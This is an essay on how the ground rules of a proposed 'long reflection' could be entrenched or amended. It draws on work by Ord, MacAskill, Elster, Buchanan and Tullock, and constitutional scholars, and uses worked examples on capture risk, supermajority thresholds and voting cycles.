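# Entrenching and Amending the Rules of a Long Reflection

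## What a long reflection is and why its rules need protecting

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what it should do with its future before doing anything it cannot undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done most to promote the idea. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate the nature of the good life. MacAskill now counts it as one candidate for "viatopia", his wider term for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future.

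The case for a long reflection starts from the risk of existential catastrophe, which Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed for good, or an intact civilisation stuck in a terrible form. *What is existential security?*, a forum digest of the book, sets out his three-phase strategy for humanity, largely in his own words. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential, which might include settling other star systems.

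MacAskill argues for waiting even once the danger has passed, because people have often been wrong about morality. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he pointed to Aristotle, who was far ahead of his time on many issues but still defended slavery as a precondition for some people's good lives. People today probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay supporting Ord's proposal, suggests that settlers who left for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, settlers sixty years ago segregation, and settlers today perhaps factory farming.

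In those interviews, MacAskill imagined a period in which extinction risk would be close to zero, people would have far more intelligence and knowledge than they have now, and perhaps ten billion of them would debate the question for 10,000 years. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of its length, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, a figure that also comes from MacAskill. Ord has since explained that he did not intend an exact proposal, and MacAskill said in 2018 that he would like to see much more work on how to structure the period. MacAskill's one firm principle was to lock in as little as possible.

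### The ground rules

A long reflection would need ground rules because ten billion people cannot deliberate for centuries without a procedure. The rules would have to cover at least membership, voting, a ban on irreversible acts, and how the rules themselves can be amended.

The membership rule sets who takes part and whose vote counts. MacAskill's ten billion participants were people, some perhaps with enhanced intellects, though he was open to gradually transferring decisions to artificial agents. Membership is harder to settle once someone can create minds to order. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that the great majority of new beings will probably be AIs and that their makers will choose their preferences. Unless the membership rule limits who may add members, a faction could win votes by creating new voters.

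Voting rules set how much agreement interim decisions and the final decision each need. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on a single goal, but he allows that some disagreements may never resolve. In that case, different parts of civilisation might pursue different values under a compromise. He also floated the more drastic idea of giving each living person an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but worried that if there is a correct answer about what matters, many people would miss it.

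The ban on irreversible acts separates a long reflection from ordinary politics. The standard example of such an act is an attempt to spread to the stars. MacAskill gives a reason to take even one breach seriously. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to settle them can keep them indefinitely. He estimates that launching small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would use only minutes or hours of the sun's output. No assembly could call the craft back after launch.

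The amendment rule determines how the other rules, and perhaps the amendment rule itself, may change. Whoever can satisfy it can change the membership rules, the voting rules and the ban.

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than an ordinary decision, for instance by requiring a supermajority of, say, two thirds of the votes. Entrenchment should prevent capture, in which a faction gains control of the process and uses it for its own ends. A faction can do this without bad intentions. MacAskill observes that people who sincerely hold a set of values have a reason to fix them in place, because leaving the matter open might let fascists take over later, and fascists can reason the same way about liberal democracy.

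Founders can use entrenchment to keep a faction out, but a faction that has gained power can also use it to stay. MacAskill describes how such a faction can extend its hold for longer and longer periods. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make it very likely that they will last another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

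### Two definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future define lock-in in two ways, and the difference matters for a long reflection. Ord defines it by the ability to change things, so lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it by uncertainty in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how far artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could make institutions permanent. They say a feature of the future locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities keeps any real probability. The uncertainty they mean is that of an observer who has seen millions of similar civilisations run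 their course, and for whom only things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people are still random.

They avoid Ord's wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. Suppose the state is run by an AI system that someone built to dislike a certain reform. The system has the physical means to carry out the reform but never will. MacAskill similarly objects that a definition based on impossibility excludes rulers who could reopen a question but keep choosing not to, even though they are among the central cases that people want the word to cover.

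The uncertainty definition also has a drawback, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. This is awkward for a long reflection, because a successful one ends in lock-in by their definition. Uncertainty about the future drops sharply once humanity has worked out what it wants and begins to act on it. The founders' brief therefore cannot be only to avoid lock-in.

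Both definitions are more useful when applied to one feature at a time. If the ground rules could change only by a unanimous vote of ten billion people, the procedure would be locked in under either definition, but the question of what to do with the galaxy might stay open. A long reflection needs roughly this combination of a fixed procedure and an open outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They add that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values.

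### The dilemma

The founders of a long reflection have to decide how firmly to fix its ground rules. If the rules are easy to change, the first faction to become dominant can rewrite them, and whatever the reflection was going to discover no longer matters. But rigid rules also preserve the founders' mistakes for as long as their good ideas.

*What is lock-in?* summarises Ord's classification of dystopias into three types. Loose rules can lead to an enforced dystopia, in which a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else. Rigid rules can produce an undesired dystopia without anyone intending harm. People in it do not want the world they have, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate on changing it. In the third type, the desired dystopia, the population is content but misguided, and no amendment rule offers much defence against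 this.

The founders' mistakes could well be serious. Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that humanity cannot reach safety without first making some of the decisions that the reflection is meant to examine. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for instance, might require a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. If he is right, the founders will write the ground rules before anyone has learned anything from the reflection, and quite possibly in a hurry.

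Stocker is just as doubtful that loose rules would hold. A group that expects a large reward for being first to explore the galaxy has a selfish reason to break the reflection early, and the more likely a breach seems, the less anyone gains by waiting. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep the period going. This seems too strong, because he assumes that breaking out is worthwhile and that milder enforcement would fail. A ban with limited but reliable policing would make breaking out less attractive. A harder problem is that a force able to stop every group on Earth from launching is itself worth capturing.

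### An example charter

A hypothetical charter illustrates the trade-off with numbers. A 100-seat assembly governs the reflection. Ordinary decisions need 51 votes, but amendments to the charter need 67, so any 34 members can block an amendment. The charter bans irreversible acts, and a court interprets it.

A faction with 51 seats can run the assembly's daily business but is 16 votes short of changing the rules. With 67 seats it can do anything the amendment rule allows, including lifting the ban. If amendments needed only 51 votes, the first majority could use its first day to cancel the next election.

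Raising the threshold for amendments lets fewer members block a correction. When an amendment needs *m* votes out of 100, 101 − *m* members can block it, which means 34 members at a threshold of 67, 26 at 75, 11 at 90, and one under unanimity. Suppose the founders made an error of Aristotle's kind and wrote an exclusion into the membership rule that 60 members now see as monstrous. Those members can repeal it at a threshold of 51, but at 67 they have to wait until seven of the other 40 change their minds, and those 40 may include the people who profit from the exclusion.

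The charter forbids irreversible acts, but the court decides which acts count as irreversible. If an ordinary majority fills the court, 51 members who are 16 votes short of changing the rules might get the same result from friendly judges, who could rule, for example, that sending an uncrewed probe to another star is mere exploration. The rules for appointing judges therefore need protection too.

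### Why duration matters

If a faction has the same chance *q* of capturing the process each year, whatever happened in earlier years, and capture is permanent, then the chance that a reflection lasting *T* years ends uncaptured is (1 − *q*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of capture | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
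| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the yearly chance of failure, *q*, is 1%, failure is almost certain within a thousand years. For even odds of lasting MacAskill's 10,000 years, *q* has to be about 0.007%, or roughly one in 14,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the general point that a society with a fixed yearly probability of entering a stable state will eventually enter one.

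These assumptions are open to doubt. The most important is that capture is permanent. MacAskill's escape velocity supports this assumption, since a faction that has captured the process can use its time to make recovery less likely. A constant yearly chance of capture, *q*, is less realistic. When the chance varies, the probability of survival is the product of each year's chance of avoiding capture, and a few bad years can dominate it. One constitutional crisis with a 30% chance of capture reduces the probability of survival as much as about 3,600 quiet years at 0.01% each.

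The yearly chance of capture could also fall over time. Ord calculated the effect of such a decline for existential risk. At a steady 1% per century, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is a little over 90%. The same calculation applies to capture. A charter with a steady risk of 1% per century, or about 0.01% per year, has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If that risk shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance is 90%. Founders could therefore accept some risk at the start if they had good reason to think the institutions would learn.

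The same arithmetic applies to correcting mistakes, with the opposite effect. If the members have a chance *c* of repealing a given founding error in any year, the error is still in place after *T* years with probability (1 − *c*)^*T*. At 1% a year, almost no error outlasts a millennium. A very long reflection can therefore manage with a slow amendment process, provided that amendment is possible, but it needs extraordinary protection against capture. This calculation ignores the harm an error does before it is repealed, which might be great.

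A short reflection reverses that advice. MacAskill (2026) adds in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of his viatopia essay, that the reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time", because superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) could do so much thinking so quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Over ten years, a 1% yearly chance of capture leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it, but a 1% yearly chance of correction leaves a 90% chance that the founders' error remains when the final decision comes. A ten-year charter would therefore need a much easier amendment rule than a ten-thousand-year one.

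A faster reflection may not be as much safer as this implies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and shifts of power, and that AGI would accelerate both, so biological humans might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. If plotting speeds up as much as deliberation does, *T* falls, *q* rises in proportion, and the odds barely change. In 2018 MacAskill also thought it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments while people made the judgements, at least for a long time, which would limit the reflection to the speed of human judgement.

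Proposals for escaping the dilemma fall into five groups. Some writers would bind the process firmly in advance, arguing that founders can foresee temptations that their successors will give in to. Others would make the rules hard but not impossible to change. A third option is for a rule to expire on a set date unless the members renew it (a sunset clause). A fourth, suggested by MacAskill's wish to lock in as little as possible, is to entrench only the rules that keep the future open. Finally, some critics argue that humanity should not put itself under a single binding process at all.

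## The case for binding the process in advance

Arguments for precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices now, usually begin with Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses the story to illustrate a kind of imperfect rationality. A perfectly rational sailor would listen to the song and sail on, but Ulysses knows he is too weak to do that, so he gets the same result by having himself tied up beforehand.

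The founders of a long reflection can reason in the same way about the people who will run it. The members may panic, or someone may offer them a fortune for permission to launch, and a decision made then could determine the future of the galaxy. The founders can take away the members' power to make that decision while everyone is calm.

### When self-binding is rational

Elster listed five conditions for binding oneself. The person must act now in order to make some later choice more likely, so a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident has not bound herself. If the act changes the options available later, it must remove at least one of them. It must start a causal process in the outside world, because a private resolution depends on the same will that the person expects to fail. It must be easier to carry out now than the right choice would be later. It must also be something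 the person does, not an omission.

Suppose the 100 members of the example charter's assembly resolve in their first week never to settle another star. The resolution fails the third condition, since nothing outside the members' own minds holds them to it. Writing the ban into the charter would bind them more firmly, because judges and officials may apply it even when a majority of 51 objects. Dismantling every launch site would bind them more firmly still. Oren Perez's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives everyday examples of such physical commitments. The mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, for instance, promoted speed bumps, which a successor would find harder to undo than a lower speed limit.

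The fourth condition is a reason to hurry. People lose little by giving up interstellar launches while nobody can launch, but they would lose a great deal once several groups have craft ready to launch.

Elster later separated the reasons for self-binding from the devices used to do it. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he names passion, changes of preference and time-inconsistency as reasons. Time-inconsistency is a tendency to rank two options differently as the date of choice approaches. People bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves from learning that they exist. The founders have to match the device to the reason.

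Suppose each of the assembly's 100 members counts this year's benefits in full and all later benefits at half. In year 10 they can lift the ban and gain 10 at once, or keep it and gain 15 in year 11. At the founding, they value these options at 5 and 7.5, so all of them want to keep the ban. In year 10 they value them at 10 and 7.5, so all of them want to lift it. The 67-vote amendment rule can't prevent this, because a supermajority helps only when at least 51 but fewer than 67 members are tempted. A one-year delay between the vote and its effect solves the problem. Both benefits then lie in the future when the members vote, so they again compare 5 with 7.5 and keep the ban.

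### Settling how to decide

Another argument for entrenchment, besides weakness of will, is that constitutional limits make self-government possible. Holmes (1988) makes this argument in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, which asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a constitutional convention that pre-empted their consent two centuries ago. He compares constitutional limits to the rules of grammar, which restrict how people may string words together but without which nobody could say anything.

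*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) restates the argument that people cannot act as a group until they settle on a way of making decisions. If the procedure is open to challenge every time, they will never decide anything else. Suppose the assembly votes 55 to 45 to admit a new class of members, and the 45 protest that a question of this weight needed 60 votes. The members could vote on that, but then the 45 could dispute how many votes this second question needs, and so on. Fixing the rules in advance, and making them hard to revise, stops the regress. The argument holds even if every member is rational and honest.

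Holmes has shown that a group needs some fixed procedure, but the founders want more than that. His argument does not favour a threshold of 51 over one of 60, and it does not support the ban on irreversible acts. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes this objection further by distinguishing precommitment, in which someone like Ulysses rules out a particular act, from "pre-decision", in which people agree to accept whatever a majority chooses, without ruling anything out.

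Kis replies that some procedures produce correct decisions more often than others. A community that entrenches the more reliable procedure therefore does exclude some decisions, the ones a worse procedure would have let through. This reply is attractive for a long reflection because nobody has to know in advance which decisions those are.

His example is the choice between an elected assembly and a direct vote of all citizens. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour the direct vote. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kis objects that voters' accuracy falls as their number rises. One vote among millions almost never changes the outcome, so people have little reason to study the question, and ignorance tends to lead them to the same errors. For example, they underestimate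 the cost of public services when they do not see the taxes that pay for them, and they misread the interests of groups unlike themselves. Legislators have the time and staff to do better, and they need votes from outside their own circle.

Suppose each of the assembly's 100 members is right 55% of the time. At least 51 of them will then be right in about 82% of votes. Ten billion voters will almost certainly get the answer wrong if each is right 49% of the time, but they will almost certainly get it right, and beat the assembly, if each is right 51% of the time. So the case for entrenching the assembly rests on the claim that ordinary voters have a systematic bias, which could become false. Cheap and honest AI advice, for instance, might remove most of a legislator's advantage. Founders who relied on Kis would therefore have a reason to let their successors revisit the choice of procedure.

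### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why people who quarrel over particular decisions might still agree on rules. Someone choosing a rule that will govern many future votes cannot tell which of those votes she will win. She therefore does best to choose a rule that would serve her reasonably well in any position, and the others have the same reason to choose it. Later writers called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. It supports binding the process early, because agreement on rules becomes harder as people learn which positions they will hold.

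Suppose the assembly has five blocs of 20 seats. Any three could form a majority, lift the ban and share out the nearest stars. Each winning bloc would gain 10 and each losing bloc would lose 25. At the founding no bloc knows which coalition will form, so each has a three-in-five chance of winning and expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4. All five therefore vote for the ban. By year 30, three of them have the ships, have agreed to act together and want to lift the ban. Their 60 seats would be enough to repeal an ordinary law, but the charter requires 67, so the ban stays in place.

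This is probably the best argument for entrenching the ban early, and it works even if everyone is rational. But it assumes that the founders don't know their prospects, and they may already know a lot about them. A government with a large lead in rocketry or AI can guess which coalition it will join. Founders are also much less certain of their future interests than of their convictions. A founder who thinks that settling the galaxy is a religious duty already knows how she will want to vote in year 30.

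The argument is weakest on membership. Buchanan and Tullock's choosers protect minorities because they might end up in one. They don't have this reason to protect people whose position they could never occupy. Founders who exclude artificial minds from the vote, for example, run no risk of turning out to be artificial minds themselves. Even behind a thick veil, an assembly of Aristotle's fellow citizens could have agreed unanimously on a constitution that let them keep their slaves.

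### Clauses that no majority can change

The strongest legal form of precommitment is the unamendable clause, which even a unanimous vote cannot change. The constitutional lawyer Richard Albert places it at the top of a five-step scale in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, a 2017 issue of Intergenerational Justice Review on how far one generation may bind the next. The scale starts with an ordinary law, which a simple majority can repeal, and rises through a law that only a supermajority can repeal, a constitutional provision under the normal amendment rule, and a constitutional provision with a harder amendment rule of its own.

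Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has a clause of this kind. Two-thirds majorities in both the parliament and the chamber that represents the federal states can amend most of the text. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in legislation, or the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, and Article 20, which defines the country as a democratic and social federal state. Konstantin Chatziathanasiou, a jurist writing in the same issue, traces the clause to the Nazis' undermining of the previous constitution. He thinks it helps expose hidden breaches, since the court can call an amendment an attack on the constitution even if it passed with the required majorities.

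That power sounds contradictory, because a valid amendment becomes part of the constitution and can hardly violate it. Yaniv Roznai, a legal scholar who studies unconstitutional constitutional amendments, answers that the people have the original power to make a constitution, while the legislature has only a delegated power to amend it. Because the legislature's power comes from the constitution, the legislature may not use it to destroy the constitution. On this theory, a court can strike down an amendment even if no written clause forbids it. India's Supreme Court held in 1973 that parliament could not amend away the "basic structure" of the constitution, although no article said so.

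If the founders of the example charter added an unamendable clause protecting elections, the court could strike down an amendment cancelling elections, whether 67 or all 100 members voted for it. A voting threshold below unanimity would not give the same protection, because a large enough faction could meet it.

Attaching the same clause to the ban on irreversible acts would be a serious mistake, because it would outlaw any irreversible act that the reflection itself recommended in the end. The clause would have to protect an exception, for example for acts approved in a specified final vote. Similarly, under Article 146 of the Basic Law, the Basic Law ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Chatziathanasiou reads this as a counterweight to Article 79(3), although German scholars dispute whether Article 146 still has any effect.

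Founders also tend to choose the wrong things to protect. According to the political theorist Jörg Tremmel, Roznai found unamendable clauses in 28% of 735 past and present constitutions. In the constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of such clauses concerned basic rights. They more often protected a form of government, usually a republic but sometimes a monarchy. The founders of the United States shielded the slave trade from amendment until 1808. Without that end date, their successors would have had no legal way to correct the wrong, short of replacing the constitution.

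Tremmel notes that entrenchment clauses usually protect other provisions but not themselves, so in theory a legislature could repeal the clause first and the protected provision afterwards. If the founders close this gap, they also remove their successors' last lawful means of undoing a mistake.

### Whom the founders bind

Elster himself raised the first serious objection. In 1979 he had suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulses. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) reports that the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind by remarking that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting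 wax in his rowers' ears.

His first complaint is that a society differs from a person struggling with temptation. We can reasonably side with the part of the person that plans over the part that gives in, but no group in a society has a special claim to speak for the whole. If 67 members of a 100-seat legislature entrench their preferences, they therefore bind the other 33 as much as themselves. His second complaint is that constitutions outlive the people who write them. Tremmel accepts that a generation may bind itself, but argues that when it binds its descendants, self-rule becomes rule by others. Thomas Jefferson made a similar complaint in 1789 and wanted constitutions to lapse after 19 years.

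The strength of the second complaint depends on how long the reflection lasts. Over 10,000 years, the founders of the charter would bind about 400 generations who never voted for it, assuming 25 years to a generation and ordinary lifespans. If superintelligent AI compressed the work into ten years, nearly everyone under the charter would have been alive at its founding, and the comparison with Ulysses would be fair again. The complaint on behalf of the outvoted 33 would remain in either case.

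Leaving each generation free does not avoid the problem, because a free generation can bind its successors too. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, describes a sequence of generations, each able to take a modest benefit for itself and leave severe harms to those who come later. If each cares only about its own time, each takes the benefit, and the fourth generation inherits the harms left by all three before it. He calls this "the tyranny of the contemporary" and proposes a global constitutional convention to guard against it. In the assembly's case, members who launch a fleet in year 50 restrict the people of year 51 more than the charter's ban did. Elster's objection is a good reason to distrust founders who say they are binding only themselves, but it does not settle whether binding the living to protect the unborn is wrong.

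Chatziathanasiou doubts that the dead can bind anyone. Unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, citizens can always ignore or replace a constitution, though doing so has drawbacks. The founders leave something closer to an offer, which each generation accepts by continuing to act on it. He uses game theory to explain why the offer still matters. In a crisis, people will resist a usurper only if they expect others to resist too, and a respected text lets them all see at once which line the usurper has crossed. This partly answers the question in *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, of what takes the place of Ulysses's ropes in a political community. It also implies that the charter would protect less as people lost respect for it, however its founders had worded the amendment rule.

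### Disagreement and weakness of will

Waldron's objection is more damaging. The story of Ulysses works because everyone, including Ulysses, agrees that swimming to the Sirens is a mistake. When a later majority wants to change a constitutional right, its members are usually sober people who disagree with the founders in good faith about what justice requires. Calling them weak-willed assumes the founders were right. Waldron adds that panics pass quickly, so a delaying procedure would deal with them and leave majority rule intact. The case of the members who discount the future supports this point, since the one-year delay worked where the supermajority failed.

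Waldron also objects to the role of judges. Ulysses's crew follow a precise order, but he compares constitutional judges to a friend who holds a drinker's car keys for the evening. If the drinker's child falls ill and nobody else can drive, the friend has to decide whether the promise still applies, and the outcome then depends on the friend's judgment. A court that applies a phrase such as "irreversible act" always has to make this kind of judgment.

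Kis replies to both objections. First, citizens who disagree about every decision can still have evidence that one procedure is more reliable than another, because they can look at who has the information and the incentive to use it. If they entrench that procedure, the losers in a later vote have less reason to think that the winners rigged the rules. Second, elected legislators, like judges, vote on their own convictions and take no binding orders from voters. If that is a reason to reject constitutional courts, it is also a reason to reject representative government, which Waldron defends. This second reply seems to show only that delegation can be legitimate, because voters can remove a legislator at the next election but cannot remove a judge with life tenure.

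Both writers assume public-spirited citizens and do not consider capture. Waldron thinks it presumptuous to expect majorities to prey on minorities. That assumption may be sensible in a working democracy, where the next parliament can repair most mistakes. It is much riskier in a body where a single majority acting in bad faith could give away the galaxy in one vote.

### What the founders' ignorance changes

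Unlike other constitution-makers, the founders of a long reflection admit that they do not know the right values. Tremmel sorts constitutional provisions by whether they are good for people and whether people want to change them. Rigidity helps when citizens mistakenly want to remove a good provision and hurts when they rightly want to remove a bad one. An ordinary founder may feel confident about which case is more likely, but the founders of a reflection cannot. Later members should be better placed to judge, because the purpose of the reflection is to find out which values are right.

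Waldron's argument from disagreement therefore carries more weight here than in ordinary politics. Ulysses is wisest before he sails, but a reflection that goes well has its wisest members at the end. If they come to disagree with the founders about what is good, that may be the first sign that the reflection is working. Entrenching a moral doctrine, or a list of who counts, would let the least informed participants overrule the best informed.

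His worry about judges also grows, because founders who don't know exactly what to forbid cannot leave precise orders as Ulysses did. They have to use broad words and trust a court to apply them to technologies and beings that they cannot picture. Germany, for example, wrote its unamendable clause with the Nazis in mind, but Chatziathanasiou notes that the court now uses it to set limits on European integration.

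Only the arguments for binding that do not depend on knowing the right values still hold. Holmes's argument for settling how to decide is one of them. Buchanan and Tullock's argument still supports rules against seizing the stars, because the founders can know that factions will be greedy without knowing what is good. Elster's objection is weaker against such rules, because they protect the later generations whose freedom concerned him.

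Albert, who thinks unamendable clauses illegitimate, has designed a substitute that he calls the "entrenchment simulator". A new provision is immune from amendment at first, perhaps for a generation. After that it can be changed, but more important provisions require larger majorities, and an amendment must win at least two votes, separated in time. The initial immunity suits a long reflection badly, because Albert intends it to give citizens time to adopt new values, and people starting a reflection have no settled values to pass on. The repeated vote is a better fit, because a panic or a bribe is less likely than a considered change of mind to last from one vote to the next. If amendments to the charter needed 67 votes on two occasions ten years apart, a majority that had learned something could still amend it by waiting. In a reflection that lasted only ten years, the second vote would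 come too late, and the founders would have to shorten the interval to months.

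## The case for rules that are hard but possible to change

Albert's rising majorities and repeated votes lie between ordinary law, which 51 members can rewrite, and a clause that can never be changed. The philosopher Christopher Zurn (2016), in *Democratic Constitutional Change*, defends this middle position on democratic grounds. He argues that people are politically free only if they can see themselves as co-authors of the laws they live under. Because they will go on disagreeing about what is right, the losers of a vote have a reason to accept the result only if the procedure was fair. He would therefore make the procedure harder to change than the policies people make with it. But he also wants every rule to stay open to revision, because earlier members may have been wrong and later members are their equals, so he rejects Germany's Article 79(3). He calls for "moderate" entrenchment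 but does not say how many votes that requires.

### Choosing the number of votes

Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* offers a method for finding how many members should have to agree to a decision. It starts from a member behind the veil of uncertainty, who expects some harm from decisions that others take against her interests. This harm would be enormous if any one member could act for the whole group. It falls as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then veto whatever would hurt her. She also expects to spend time and effort and make concessions to reach agreement, and this burden grows as more members have to agree. The best rule for her minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the expected burden.

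Agreement gets harder to reach as more votes are required, most sharply near unanimity. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a proposal needs every vote, each member can demand the whole benefit in exchange for her consent, because no other vote can replace hers. When it needs fewer votes, the proposers can drop a member who asks too much and turn to someone else. Their example is a zoning rule under which 20% of the neighbouring owners can block a new use for a plot of land. Getting the consent of the other 80% is much easier than getting everyone's.

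Americans faced this problem under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which let any single state block an amendment. Bloom and Tebbe (2015) recount in *Countersupermajoritarianism*, a review of a book on constitutional change, that the framers of its replacement turned to supermajorities to escape unanimity, and that the new constitution took effect with the consent of nine of the thirteen states.

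Here is the method applied to the example charter, with invented numbers. Suppose the effort of reaching agreement is 2,500 divided by the smallest number of members who can together block a proposal. Suppose also that, for each member whose consent the rule doesn't require, the expected harm is one unit for routine business and four units for amendments that affect people's rights.

| Votes required | Cost of agreement | Harm (routine) | Total (routine) | Harm (rights) | Total (rights) |
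|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 49 | 99 | 196 | 246 |
| 67 | 74 | 33 | 107 | 132 | 206 |
| 76 | 100 | 24 | 124 | 96 | 196 |
| 91 | 250 | 9 | 259 | 36 | 286 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

On these curves, the best rule is 51 votes for routine business and 76 for rights. A decision has to be four times as harmful to justify raising the threshold from 51 to 76, which halves the blocking minority from 50 members to 25, and 25 times as harmful to justify raising it to 91. The method does not favour 51 as such. Buchanan and Tullock remark that simple majority would be special only if one of the curves had a sharp bend at the halfway point, and they see no reason to expect one.

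Lifting the ban on irreversible acts by mistake could be millions of times worse than a routine error, but that alone does not make unanimity the best threshold under the formula. Buchanan and Tullock count the bargains that never happen as part of the cost of agreement, and if settling the galaxy would be good, never agreeing to do it would also be an enormous loss. Multiplying both curves by a million leaves the best threshold unchanged. The case for a high threshold on the ban therefore has to come from a difference between the two errors. A failure to agree this year can be corrected next year, but a launch cannot be reversed. That difference supports a threshold well above 51, but not a rule that lets one member block the change for ever.

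The method also bears on who would join. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will let a group decide more things when its decisions require wider consent, up to the point where bargaining takes too much time and effort. A country with its own rockets, of the kind Stocker worried about, would be more willing to submit its launches to an assembly that needs 67 votes for a decision than to one that needs 51.

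They admit that their analysis has little relevance when one identifiable group already has a clear advantage and expects to keep it. A government far ahead in rocketry, for example, might be in that position. The curves also leave out the harm that a bad membership rule does to the beings it excludes, so the members could choose a threshold that suits them perfectly and makes the exclusion nearly permanent.

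### Amendments that go in circles

A threshold is also meant to stop amendments from undoing one another forever, but 67 votes out of 100 may not be enough. Suppose four blocs of 25 members are choosing among four versions of the membership rule, and they rank them ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. If version A is in force, 75 members prefer D. Once D is in force, 75 prefer C, then 75 prefer B, and then 75 prefer A. Four amendments, each with more than the required 67 votes, bring the assembly back to where it started. Whoever controls the agenda can stop the cycle at the version they like. With enough blocs and versions, such cycles are possible under any threshold short of unanimity.

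Economists usually study this problem by treating each member's favourite policy, her ideal point, as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent issue. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with *n* issues, a threshold of *n*/(*n* + 1) is needed to guarantee that some policy is safe from replacement. The threshold is one half for one issue, two thirds for two and three quarters for three.

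These are worst cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% majority rule eliminates all cycles if the members' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict individual preferences, and in the simplest version of their model each member prefers whichever of two options is nearer to her ideal point. They also require the ideal points to cover a region without gaps or dents (a convex region), and members may not bunch into separate clusters.

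The number comes from geometry. The members who prefer a proposal to the status quo all lie on one side of a line, halfway between the two options. If the average of all the ideal points (the mean) lies on the other side, only so many members can be on the proposal's side. When the ideal points fill a convex region evenly, the maximum share is

1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*

For one issue, the maximum is 50%. For two issues, the worst region is a triangle. A line through its centre of mass, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long and therefore four ninths of the area. The remaining five ninths, or 55.6%, is the maximum. The maximum rises to 57.8% for three issues and 61.4% for ten, and approaches 63.2% as the number of issues grows. If the points thin out smoothly towards the edges, the maximum is slightly higher for each number of issues but never exceeds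 63.2%.

So a member at the mean would also prefer any proposal that wins 64% of the votes. Every successful amendment therefore moves the rules closer to the mean, and a series of amendments can never return them to where they started. Once the rules reach the mean, no alternative can win. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, later proved that the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable at 64% under more general conditions. The charter's 67% threshold is high enough to meet this requirement, but a 60% threshold would not be if the members disagreed about many issues at once.

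The guarantee holds whether or not the mean member is right, but only while opinions do not change. It also depends heavily on the assumption of similar attitudes. The four blocs above violate that assumption, and a debate about the good life might well produce similar blocs, each with a consistent doctrine and no members whose views fall in between.

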